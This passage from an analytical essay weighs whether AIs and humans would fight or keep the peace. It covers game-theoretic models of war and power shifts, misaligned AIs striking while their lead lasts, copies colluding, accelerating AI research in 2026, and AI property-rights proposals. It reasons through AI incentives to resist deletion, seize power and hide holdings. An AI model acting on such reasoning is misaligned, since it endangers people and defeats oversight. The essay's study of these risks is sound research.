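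No such division exists if each side thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, because each then expects 64% from war. Goldstein thinks humans and AIs are especially likely to disagree in this way because humans find it hard to measure what AIs can do, the two sides have never fought, and many people may assume AIs will always be docile.

Even if both sides agree on the odds of winning a war, a deal can fail because of a power shift, a change in relative strength fast enough to undo an earlier bargain. In an invented example, humans and AIs divide an income of 100 every year. Each year's income counts for 10% less than the year before's, so the total is worth 1,000 today. Humans have an 80% chance of winning a war now, and the war would destroy a fifth of everything, so fighting now is worth 640 to them.

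Suppose humans wait a year instead, and the AIs let them keep the whole 100 in the meantime. If humans' chance of winning has fallen to 70% by then, the AIs will have to offer them only 560, which is worth 504 today. Adding the 100 makes waiting worth 604, so humans do better to attack at once. If their chance had fallen only to 78%, waiting would be worth 662 and they would keep the peace. Humans break even if their chance falls by five percentage points a year. The AIs might sincerely promise better terms for later years to avoid a war, but by then they would be strong enough to break the promise.

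Goldstein mentions Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and some scholars' view that Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia from growing stronger. Fast shifts in power are more dangerous partly because the declining side has less time to arm itself, find allies or negotiate a settlement. Goldstein expects AIs to grow stronger quickly as developers use more data and computing power, as new abilities appear without warning, and as AIs help to improve AIs.

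Some disputes are also hard to settle by compromise because the side that concedes will be weaker in every later dispute. This would happen to AIs if they let humans keep an off-switch, and to humans if they let AIs improve themselves.

In this account humans have the motive to strike first, though AIs that foresee the attack may strike before them. Neither side has to want the other's property to attack, but the winner could take it all. Goldstein limits the argument to AIs about as powerful as humans, since much stronger AIs would lose little by fighting. The argument therefore applies to the years before the world of 2100 that Filan described. By 2100 humans would have little strength left to lose, but each generation of AIs would expect a stronger one to replace it, as humans had earlier.

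### Where would a war stop?

Enemies often limit a war by recognising the same boundaries, such as a river, a border or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. Goldstein gives each side a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side fights a total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a side does better by fighting a limited war only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

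The usual limits on escalation work because each side has something similar to lose. An army may spare enemy cities so that the enemy spares its own, but AIs may have no cities, civilians or prisoners of war. Their data centres may stand inside human cities, so humans could hardly attack them without killing people. Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory, such as Antarctica. He also mentions a 1955 idea from the physicist Leo Szilard. Applied to AIs, it would have both sides publish lists matching each human city with a computing cluster that would be destroyed in return.

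If humans and AIs both owned property under the same law, each side could expect the other to spare what it owned. But AIs would need time to acquire property, and both sides would need time to see that the other respected their property. If AIs became stronger than humans within three years, there would be little time for either.

### AIs with a temporary advantage

After Barnett sketched an early version of his argument against an AI takeover, a critic replied that misaligned AIs might have to act fast. The critic argued that powerful AI would help humans learn how to align AIs, and that humans with aligned AIs could then compete with misaligned ones. Misaligned AIs that were far ahead of humans would therefore suspect that their lead was temporary. They would probably use violence, because a large transfer of power is hard to negotiate quickly and negotiating would give up the advantage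 of surprise. Another commenter added that present AIs would have the same reason to hurry if they expected the next generation to have goals they disliked, even if humans hadn't solved alignment.

Barnett answered that this assumes what he disputes, that misaligned AIs would unite against humans and aligned AIs. But he agreed that a rapid change in power was a real problem, and thought this argument for expecting a violent takeover was significantly stronger than the others he had set out to answer. The critic also feared that if AIs could own property but not vote, and accumulated more than 95% of all capital within a few years, human governments might tax it away or seize it. Barnett hoped that institutions would be flexible enough to adapt.

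His reply is a good answer to the idea that all misaligned AIs would act together, but a single model family could also expect its lead to end. Suppose it has a 5% chance of seizing everything this year and no chance next year. It has nothing to lose by trying if its developers are going to delete it anyway, but it would do better to wait if it could keep savings worth a tenth of everything. Assadi argues that AIs will protect idle owners because the AIs expect to become obsolete themselves. That argument therefore depends on old models being able to keep what they earned. If they can't, faster replacement gives them more reason to attack.

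### Could AI progress run away?

Assadi gives a 5 to 10% chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs would improve their own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. He uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which the outcome depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort to date doubles.

When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but the next improvement may be harder to find. If *r* is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for this. If *r* is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 71% as long as the last, so the first three might take 12, 8.5 and 6 months. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so the first three might take 12, 24 and 48 months.

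The estimates of *r* are very noisy. The one Assadi trusts most is also the lowest, and comes from the chess program Stockfish. Epoch AI, a research group, could count the contributions of Stockfish's developers over time. Research on crops such as soybeans usually gives an *r* below 1, while estimates for semiconductors lie between 2.5 and 5. From these estimates, Assadi concludes that *r* for recent AI research is perhaps 50% likely to be above 1.

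He then lowers the probability sharply because recent AI progress has relied on more chips and more data. An intelligence explosion would leave no time to build many new chips, and the AIs would have to produce all their own data. They could discover new facts about chess that way, but not about geography. This is a good reason to go below 50%, but he doesn't calculate how far, so his 5 to 10% is largely a judgement.

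That judgement looks too low given evidence from later in 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves. Сизов's *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on that post, gives Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude leads 26% of the company's research and development, up from practically nothing at the start of the year. Claude also works with employees on about 90% of what they do.

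METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had staff working inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises their finding that scores on Anthropic's main capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models lowers this figure to 1.4, and other choices of method give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. If friendly evaluators with eleven weeks of access are left with such a wide range, two sides preparing for war could easily disagree about who would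 win.

Even if Claude did 26% of the work instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast if the rest took as long as before. If METR's higher estimates are right, much of the gain must come from the work that people still lead with Claude's help.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The first conclusion weakens Assadi's reason for going so far below 50%. We can't infer *r* from it, however, because Anthropic's chip supply was still growing, and because progress can speed up for a while even with *r* below 1 as AIs take over a larger share of the research.

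Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that the company crosses when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it. She says a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the review.

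This speed-up followed an earlier one. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best models' scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024, almost exactly when METR's comparison period begins. If both estimates hold for Anthropic's models, those models were improving about 3.6 times as fast in late 2026 as in early 2024.

Even without an explosion, such a pace would shorten the period in which humans and AIs work together. Assadi expects this period to be long because AIs have an uneven mix of skills. A person who can solve olympiad mathematics problems can also change a light bulb, but an AI that can solve them may not be able to. Employers would therefore need both humans and AIs for years, and AIs would come to depend on human property law. But faster progress would close the gaps in AIs' skills sooner. Thirty years of progress at the old pace would take about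 16 years at 1.9 times that pace, and less if progress kept accelerating.

### Many upheavals in one human lifetime

Human property has to survive any wars and revolutions among AIs, which may come quickly if AIs think fast. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines computer emulations of human brains that typically experience a thousand years in one calendar year. He warns that their civilisation would protect human assets only while it remained stable, and that nobody could promise stability for tens of thousands of subjective years.

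As a rough illustration, suppose a society has a 1% chance of a major upheaval in each year that its members experience. A human who retires for 30 years has a 74% chance of seeing no upheaval if the AIs live at human speed, but only a 5% chance if they live ten times faster. At a hundred times human speed, the chance is practically zero. Not every upheaval destroys property rights, as the survival of many British estates shows, but a retired human's property would have to survive many of them.

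Barnett doubted that faster minds would mean more frequent wars. He argued that economic growth has greatly increased the number of good decisions people make each year, yet wars don't seem to have become more common. He also expected developers to give up speed for quality, as with GPT-4, which produced text more slowly than GPT-3.5. He guessed that AIs doing the hardest jobs would end up no more than ten to a hundred times faster than people.

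His critic replied that economic growth has never made anyone think ten times faster, and that the speed of thought might rise a thousandfold. On the assumption used here, even Barnett's guess would be alarming. If AIs were a hundred times faster than people, their legal order would have to be a hundred times more stable per year of their experience to give a retired human the original 74%. Barnett's position therefore depends on how often wars happen being tied to calendar time rather than the speed of thought, which nobody has yet been able to test.

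### Do copies want the same thing?

Two copies of a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to fight, since neither would care which of them made the paperclips. One critic raised this point against Mijic's comparison of AIs with firms and their employees. Competing firms keep each other honest because their members want different things, but instances of one scheming model might all want the same thing. Developers can also change millions of instances at once with a single update, which no government can do to its citizens.

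But shared training doesn't always produce shared goals, because some goals refer to the agent that has them. Two AIs with identical software may each want their own bank balance to grow, and each would then gain by robbing the other. Barnett calls such goals indexical preferences and thinks AIs might well have them. He also expects instances of a model to differ because developers adjust it for different jobs.

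*Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, a post on AI risk writer Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, raises the opposite possibility, that AIs from different developers could have similar aims. If common training methods reward AIs for pleasing people, many separately built AIs might end up seeking "digital representations of human approval".

The AIs in his example could cooperate or compete, depending on their goals. If each AI wanted as many approval records as possible to exist anywhere, all of them could work together. If each wanted only its own record to be high, they would compete despite having similar goals. They might still rob humans together, but each would have to worry about what its partners would do next. So even if we knew that all AIs had similar training, we would also need to know whether each AI's goals referred to itself.

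### How many families are there now?

In late 2026 three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest public models, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. One of Barnett's critics expects the market to narrow further, because training a leading model costs billions of dollars and most customers would rather pay for the best one or for a smaller model derived from it.

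Each of these families can have many instances. According to Сизов, more than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at the same time in August 2026, presumably most of them copies of Claude. If those copies had a common goal that conflicted with Anthropic's, the company would face something more like one opponent than 30,000 employees with different ambitions.

Models from different developers don't always behave alike, though. In the games described earlier, Anthropic's models cooperated much more often than Google's. If the developers' training choices explain that gap, it supports Barnett's expectation that variations in training will make AIs behave differently. It would be weaker evidence that their goals differ, because two AIs with the same goals may act differently if they expect different behavior from their partners.

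Variety would also help humans and other AIs respond to collusion. Mijic suggests that if instances of one model collude, employers should identify all the related instances and exclude them. He thinks this would be fairly easy because such AIs would tend to scheme early and often. Employers could do this if they had four model families to choose from, but they could hardly do it if nearly all their workers came from one family.

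Goldstein also recommends building AIs that think in very different ways, to make it harder for them to act together. He borrows an example from Schelling in which a man with six bullets holds off a mob of twenty. The mob could overpower him if its members acted together, but nobody wants to be among the first six to attack.

### How the two combine

Fast progress can make one of several model families dominant even if its lead in time never grows. Suppose one family is six months ahead of three equally strong rivals. If AI strength doubles every two years, the leader is 1.19 times as strong as each rival and has 28% of the four families' combined strength. If strength doubles every three months, the same six-month lead makes it four times as strong as each rival, and its share rises to 57%. Under the rule used in the coalition models, the leader could then win alone.

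Barnett expects no such dominance because power among people, nations and companies is usually spread out, and one of them rarely holds more than 80% of it. But those examples come from a world where economies take decades to double.

| | Progress takes decades | Progress takes a few years |
|---|---|---|
| Several families of similar strength | AIs build up savings under the same law as humans, and each family has rivals to fear if the law breaks down | Families check each other at first, but each may soon fall behind and so has reason to strike early |
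| One family much stronger than the rest | Humans and other AIs have time to notice and respond, but the law stops restraining the family once it can win alone | Only the family's own goals restrain it |

The bottom row assumes that instances of the dominant family share a goal. If each instance cared mainly about its own wealth, the family could contain millions of rivals, and humans would be about as safe as in the row above.

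The evidence from 2026 best fits the top right of the table, where there are several strong developers and progress is rapid. Developers could try to move to the left of the table by slowing down. Goldstein proposes capping increases in AI capabilities and restricting AIs' ability to improve AIs, and Anthropic notes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for developers to coordinate on a slower pace. Mijic objects that slowing AI down would give whoever moved first a bigger advantage, and that centralising development to make it safer would make it easier for a future system to exclude humans. A government that merged the leading laboratories to control their pace might therefore gain time but lose the rivalry between model families. If separate developers agreed to slow down together, they would keep that rivalry, but each would be tempted to break the agreement.

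## Would property and contract rights for AIs prevent a split between AIs and humans?

AIs can save under the same law as humans only if that law lets them own property, which it currently doesn't. A company owns each AI, keeps whatever it earns, and may delete or retrain it at any time. Even AIs with nothing else in common would therefore share a grievance against humans.

Assadi thinks this is how "AIs against humans" could become a focal point for a coalition, and that giving AIs rights is the most natural way to avoid it. An AI with no wages or savings would lose nothing in a revolution, so having them would give it a reason not to join one. The argument doesn't require AIs to feel resentment. An AI that wants to prove theorems has a reason to resist deletion because it couldn't prove any afterwards.

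### Slave revolts

Assadi supports his proposal with two slave revolts that he says led to indiscriminate massacres of free people. He writes that in the Third Servile War of 73 to 71 BC, slaves crucified the Roman citizens they captured. The ancient historian Appian mentions only one such crucifixion, which Spartacus carried out to show his own troops what would happen to them if they lost. Appian also reports that Spartacus killed 300 Roman prisoners to avenge a fellow commander. The mass crucifixion came afterwards, when the Roman general Crassus crucified about 6,000 captured rebels along the road from Capua to Rome. Some free farm workers also joined the revolt, so the two sides weren't divided strictly into slave and free.

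Assadi's other case, Haiti in 1804, fits his claim better, but the massacre came long after the revolt began. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose in 1791, and France abolished slavery there within three years. Laurent Dubois's history of the revolution, *Avengers of the New World* (2004), describes how Toussaint Louverture, a former slave who came to govern the colony, encouraged exiled white planters to return to their estates. In 1802 Napoleon sent an army to retake control and restored slavery in nearby Guadeloupe. People in Saint-Domingue concluded that they would be next, and drove the French out. Their leader, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of the remaining French only after this victory, and perhaps 3,000 to 5,000 died. He spared many Poles who had deserted Napoleon's army. The 1805 constitution barred white people from owning property, except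 Poles, Germans and some women.

So the former slaves lived alongside their former owners for several years and turned on them as a class after France tried to take their freedom back. This supports giving AIs rights, but it also suggests that a government that granted rights and later withdrew them could be in more danger than one that never granted any.

Owning property kept free people of colour in Saint-Domingue apart from the slaves for years, until French policy turned both groups against France. Free people of colour owned perhaps a quarter of the colony's slaves, and many defended slavery. But they lacked equal political rights, and in 1790 some took up arms to get them. In 1802 several of their officers fought for Napoleon, then changed sides and joined Dessalines.

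On AXRP, Assadi also recalled the debate in Virginia after Nat Turner's revolt of August 1831, in which rebels killed about 55 white people. He remembered somebody comparing slaveholding to running a tiger farm, profitable for the farmer but dangerous for the neighbours. Alison Freehling's history of the debate, *Drift Toward Dissolution* (1982), supports the general point, since much of the backing for ending slavery came from western Virginia, where few people owned slaves. But the delegates voted 73 to 58 against acting, and the legislature then tightened the rules on black preaching and meetings. AI companies frightened by a rebellious model might likewise monitor their models more closely instead of paying them wages.

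The end of slavery in Britain's colonies is better evidence for Assadi, though he doesn't use it. Britain freed about 800,000 people there in the 1830s, and they did not massacre the planters, even though Parliament had paid £20 million to the owners and nothing to the freed people. But British troops were still in the colonies, and no human government could count on a similar advantage over much stronger AIs.

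### Why attack pays under present law

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein use a game with two players, "humans" and "AIs". Each player either attacks the other or ignores it and pursues its own goals. An attack by humans can mean deleting AIs, retraining them or taking total control of them. An attack by AIs is anything that would permanently stop humans from pursuing their goals.

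| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore humans | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore them, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for AIs either way, and the same is true for humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

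The numbers are invented, but Salib and Goldstein explain why companies would behave like this. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%, so the owner will want to replace it. The company gets the benefit of replacing it, while everyone who might help enforce the shutdown shares the risk of retaliation. Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't deter it, because it already expects to be deleted.

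The game has only two players and treats all AIs as one of them, so it can't show whether AIs would unite. It tests whether rights could keep the peace if they already had. Salib and Goldstein think the assumption of unity may be realistic for the first human-level AI, since its copies might share one goal and act as a single decision-maker. If many AIs competed, some would have human partners and customers, and the case for attacking would be weaker than in the game.

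### Why a right not to be deleted would not be enough

People who worry that AIs might suffer often propose protecting them from the worst treatment, such as by giving them a right not to be deleted or given new goals against their will. Companies could still make them work all the time. Salib and Goldstein represent such rights by moving 1,500 points from humans to AIs when humans exploit AIs and the AIs obey, which leaves the AIs with 1,500 and humans with 3,500. The AIs now get more by obeying than by attacking, which would bring them only 1,000, and humans still get more by exploiting AIs than by leaving them alone.

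This peace could break down if humans became kinder and stopped exploiting AIs, because AIs could then get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by staying peaceful. It also depends on the exact numbers. If attacking a peaceful opponent brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer would satisfy both sides. Humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for AIs, which would leave humans with less than the 3,000 they could get by not exploiting AIs at all.

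AIs would also have reason to doubt that the protection would last, because all of it comes from humans, who would save money by withdrawing it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. The promise resembles a right not to be deleted, but a stored model earns nothing and couldn't go to court if Anthropic broke the promise.

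### How repeated trade changes the game

Salib and Goldstein propose small deals between humans and AIs. For example, a human lets an AI use some computers for its own purposes, and the AI designs a vaccine in return. If either side cheats, a court can award damages, and both can trade again the next day. A contract not to attack each other would not solve the problem, because no court would be left to punish the side that broke it.

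In the game, each successful trade brings both sides 3 points. An attack still brings up to 5,000 points, but it ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001 points, so peace is worth more than even a successful surprise attack. Unlike a right not to be deleted, property and contract rights don't require either side to give anything up.

The sum leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed to keep the peace, but this is true only if the players are patient enough. If each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000, and attacking is still better. An AI that discounts the future by 5% a year would keep the peace only if a year's trade with humans were worth more than about 5% of what it could gain by attacking.

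Humans who don't work would find that condition hard to meet. They could sell land and minerals, but as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, such trade lasts only until the AIs have bought what they want. If both sides could foresee the last useful trade, each would plan to attack at that point, and each would then have reason to attack a little earlier. Peace in this game therefore depends on trade with no known end, so AIs must keep wanting human labour.

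Whether property and contract rights would prevent a split may depend on which resources AIs lack. An AI short of chips might pay humans to maintain its servers, because humans don't need chips to survive. An AI short of energy would be competing with humans for it, and Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let humans "starve in the dark".

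Two studies they cite suggest different reasons why trade brings peace. The economist Saumitra Jha found in 2013 that Indian towns where Hindus and Muslims had traded for centuries had less religious violence. Muslim traders there had connections across the Indian Ocean that Hindus could neither copy nor seize, which supports Salib and Goldstein's emphasis on useful work. In a 2019 experiment by Jha and Moses Shayo, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These shareholders didn't need to employ any Palestinians, so the result is closer to Assadi's idea that owning part of an economy gives people a reason to protect it. But the gains from peace came from an economy in which both peoples worked.

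The game can still end in war when AIs have contract rights, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack as well. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, an AI should trade only if it thinks humans are more than 50% likely to do the same. If peaceful trade is worth 10,000, a 17% chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant rights early, while AIs are still weak. Giving up the chance to exploit AIs would be a believable sign of peaceful intentions because humans would lose something by doing it.

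The proposal would give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Contracts would be of little use to an AI if its owner could confiscate the payment, and people who were free to destroy an AI would threaten it instead of making it offers. Barnett adds that legal autonomy would give AIs less reason to be deceptive about what they want. For example, an AI could openly ask to leave its job if it wouldn't be deleted for asking.

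### Would wages reward alignment?

Assadi's argument from obsolescence does not depend on demand for human labour. He also argues that paying AIs wages would give companies a commercial reason to solve alignment. If an AI could keep its pay, the company that made it could recover the cost of training only by building an AI that wanted to hand the money over.

Filan asked on AXRP why companies would need this incentive when the danger of a slave revolt already gives them one. Assadi answered with the tiger farm analogy, arguing that a revolt would threaten everyone, so a company bears only part of the risk it creates. But a company whose income depended on its AI's goodwill would itself lose money if the AI were poorly aligned.

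Filan also wondered whether AI rights would in effect pause AI development, since nobody would pay to train a worker who could leave and keep all its wages. Assadi replied that the proposal would act as a pause only if alignment turned out to be hard, and that a pause might then be welcome. He compared the training cost to a signing bonus but agreed that the comparison fails, because training makes up roughly half of a model's lifetime cost and no employer pays a signing bonus that large. He was open to a compromise in which the company that trained the AI owned a share of its earnings.

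Filan's strongest objection was that if a company can make an AI give away its wages, it can presumably make the AI do anything else, so property rights would add little to human safety. Assadi agreed that this would be true if alignment were guaranteed forever, but he wants the law in place before AIs' values drift. He guessed that the risk of human extinction or slavery would be 5 to 10% with AI property rights and perhaps twice that without them.

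These two parts of Assadi's case don't fit together well. An AI that hands all its wages to its maker has no savings, so it has no stake in keeping property secure. It would acquire one only after its values had drifted enough that it kept the money, and by then it might be strong enough not to need the law. A company that took a fixed share of earnings would avoid this problem, but it would have less reason to align the AI, because it would get its share whatever the AI wanted.

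The reward is also for loyalty to a company, and that loyalty may not extend to other people. A model could pay its maker faithfully and cheat everyone else, or pay for ten years while it waited for a chance to stop. Assadi believes Anthropic could already train a version of Claude to hand over its wages. Filan thought this might become harder once AIs could stay on one task for about six months. No developer has tested this by giving a model wages it could keep.

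Even with every right Assadi proposes, AIs might have no savings to protect if their own copies bid wages down. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to copy themselves without oversight, because the copies could soon outnumber humans and act together. Limiting copies would also keep wages up, and might do more than the right to be paid to help AIs build savings.

### Taxes, votes and unequal rights

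A critic of the shared-law view feared that human governments might seize the wealth of AIs that could not vote. If AIs owned 95% of everything, seizing it would make humans 20 times richer. Humans might still hold back because they needed the AIs to keep working, or because the AIs would fight back.

Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and immigrants often have secure property without full political rights. Governments rarely tax them into ruin, since that would drive away useful business. But a foreign company can usually leave and can often complain to its own government. An AI might have neither option if every country taxed AIs the same way.

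Salib and Goldstein also quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition's confiscation of wealth from merchants descended from converted Jews. Lenders couldn't recover what imprisoned merchants owed them, and foreigners became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants in general. The confiscations clearly frightened people outside the targeted group, but the Inquisition continued. It kept the assets and used them to find more victims, while merchants and lenders bore the losses. A human tax office might likewise keep taking AI wealth after this had begun to damage trade.

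AIs could use votes to defend themselves against such taxes, but also to rewrite property law at humans' expense. If every instance had a vote, a company could win an election by starting enough copies. Salib and Goldstein don't take a firm position on political rights for AIs. A constitution could require both human and AI voters to approve any change to property law, which would protect each group from the other as long as both obeyed it. But it would have to treat AIs as a separate group of voters, and that legal division could become the basis for a coalition.

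Salib and Goldstein's proposal would keep that line too. It would deny AIs the rights to improve themselves, to copy themselves and to have full privacy. These limits are sensible, since AIs that improved quickly or hid their strength could upset the balance with humans. The proposal would also forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence, require them to report how they use computing power, and fine them heavily for violations. The fines would work only because AIs had property to lose. But AIs of every kind would still be barred from some things that humans may do, as the free people of colour in Saint-Domingue were barred from some things that whites could do. The AIs might unite to have those restrictions repealed.

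### Losing everything lawfully

Even if AIs never broke the law, they could write contracts that humans can't judge. American policy towards Native Americans after 1887 shows how much people can lose this way. The Dawes Act divided tribal land into individual plots, which the government at first held in trust so that the owners could not sell them. As officials lifted this protection and gave owners full title, the land became easier to lose, and many owners sold cheaply or lost their plots over unpaid taxes. Native American land fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934. The government took much of this by declaring it surplus, but by the usual estimate, owners with full individual title lost some 27 million acres.

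Humans could ask for the protection that children have in most American states, where a child who signs a contract can cancel it later. If humans could cancel contracts with AIs, a swindle would do less harm, but honest AIs would be less willing to trade with them. A trustworthy AI adviser would be more useful if humans could tell which advisers to trust.

Fair contracts would not keep humans' share of wealth from shrinking. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* argues that owners could keep control of an economy only by capturing all the value it creates. To do that, they would need to know exactly how much each AI could afford to pay for the use of their capital. Feudal landlords came close to knowing this about their tenants because harvests were fairly predictable and tenants had nowhere else to go. Owners in a fast-changing economy can't know it, so AIs would keep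 some of the gains and reinvest them.

If AIs keep 1% of the gains in each round of growth, and the human share shrinks by 1% each time, humans go from owning everything to owning half after 69 rounds. If AIs keep half, humans own about 3% after five rounds. The essay suggests that existing owners today probably keep less than half of the value from new growth. A round might last a human generation now, but faster growth would shorten it.

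Humans might also lose control long before they lost ownership. Shareholders rarely know what happens inside the companies they own, and managers have more time and information. With AI managers, that gap would be much wider, and a human could own most of a company without being able to tell whether its managers were acting in her interest.

One reader of the essay replied that humans with well-aligned AIs would keep most of their capital, even if unaligned AIs competed with them. Similarly, aristocrats would not have fallen behind if they had owned 60% of capital in 1800 and 60% of the industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching them. This reply is strong, but it relies on alignment rather than property law to protect humans.

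Salib and Goldstein give a different reason why humans might keep a large share. As farms and factories became more efficient in the twentieth century, their products became cheaper and their share of the economy shrank, while the share of services that still needed a lot of human time grew. If AIs made most goods very cheap, people might spend most of their money on work that only humans could do. This would help a nurse or a musician as long as customers preferred a human, but would do less for a retired landowner.

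In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. If AIs paid the taxes and did the work, officials would have less reason to care about human voters, and AI-run businesses could lobby for laws that suited them. Those laws would make the businesses richer and so able to fund more lobbying. Each change, such as moving homes to make room for a power station or cutting a pension that had become expensive, might look reasonable.

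Human owners and voters might notice that things were going badly and try to change course, but that may not be enough, because a country that restrained its AI businesses would fall behind its rivals. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* is less pessimistic about politics, predicting that human political power will outlast human economic power and that governments will probably support people who no longer work. This support would keep people fed, but it would not help them defend their property once their political power had also faded.

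The essay proposes that humans prevent the emergence of independent AIs that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves, whereas Assadi would give such AIs wages and property. The essay's plan would be safer if humans could reliably keep AIs from becoming independent. But if some became independent anyway, a law that didn't let them own anything would give them less reason to obey it.

### The law in late 2026

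American law is moving away from AI rights. Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, and legislators elsewhere have proposed similar ones. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would also forbid AIs from owning property, managing companies or marrying. Federal courts have ruled that an AI can't be the inventor on a patent or the author of a copyrighted work, so AIs can't even own what they create.

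AIs nevertheless make contracts every day on people's behalf. Under a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, software can make a binding contract even if no human reviews it, but the parties are the people or companies using the software. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, a Fortune report from December 2026, describes personal agents called Dots that shop through the accounts their users connect. The user owns the purchases and pays the bill, so the agent has no stake in the market where it shops.

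In October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (Catholic World News, 2026). Air Canada had already tried to avoid responsibility in a similar way after its chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong information about a discount. The airline suggested the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and made the airline pay. If AIs were legal persons, a company could assign its riskiest work to an AI with no money, leaving victims with no one to sue who could pay damages.

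The Pope's objection is a good reason to keep developers liable, or to make AIs carry insurance, but it doesn't show that AIs should own nothing. Companies are legal persons too, and courts can still punish the people who run them. Salib and Goldstein could also answer that an AI with savings can pay for some of the harm it does, so humans don't have to cover all of it.

Denying AIs personhood may not keep them from controlling property. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up an American limited liability company, write rules that make it follow an AI's decisions, and then withdraw. Other lawyers dispute that courts would uphold such an arrangement, but an AI could get a similar result by paying a human to sign whatever it decided. The AI would then have wealth to protect, as Assadi hopes, but no court would recognise the wealth as its own. The human could take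 the money, and the AI would have reason to hide what it controlled.
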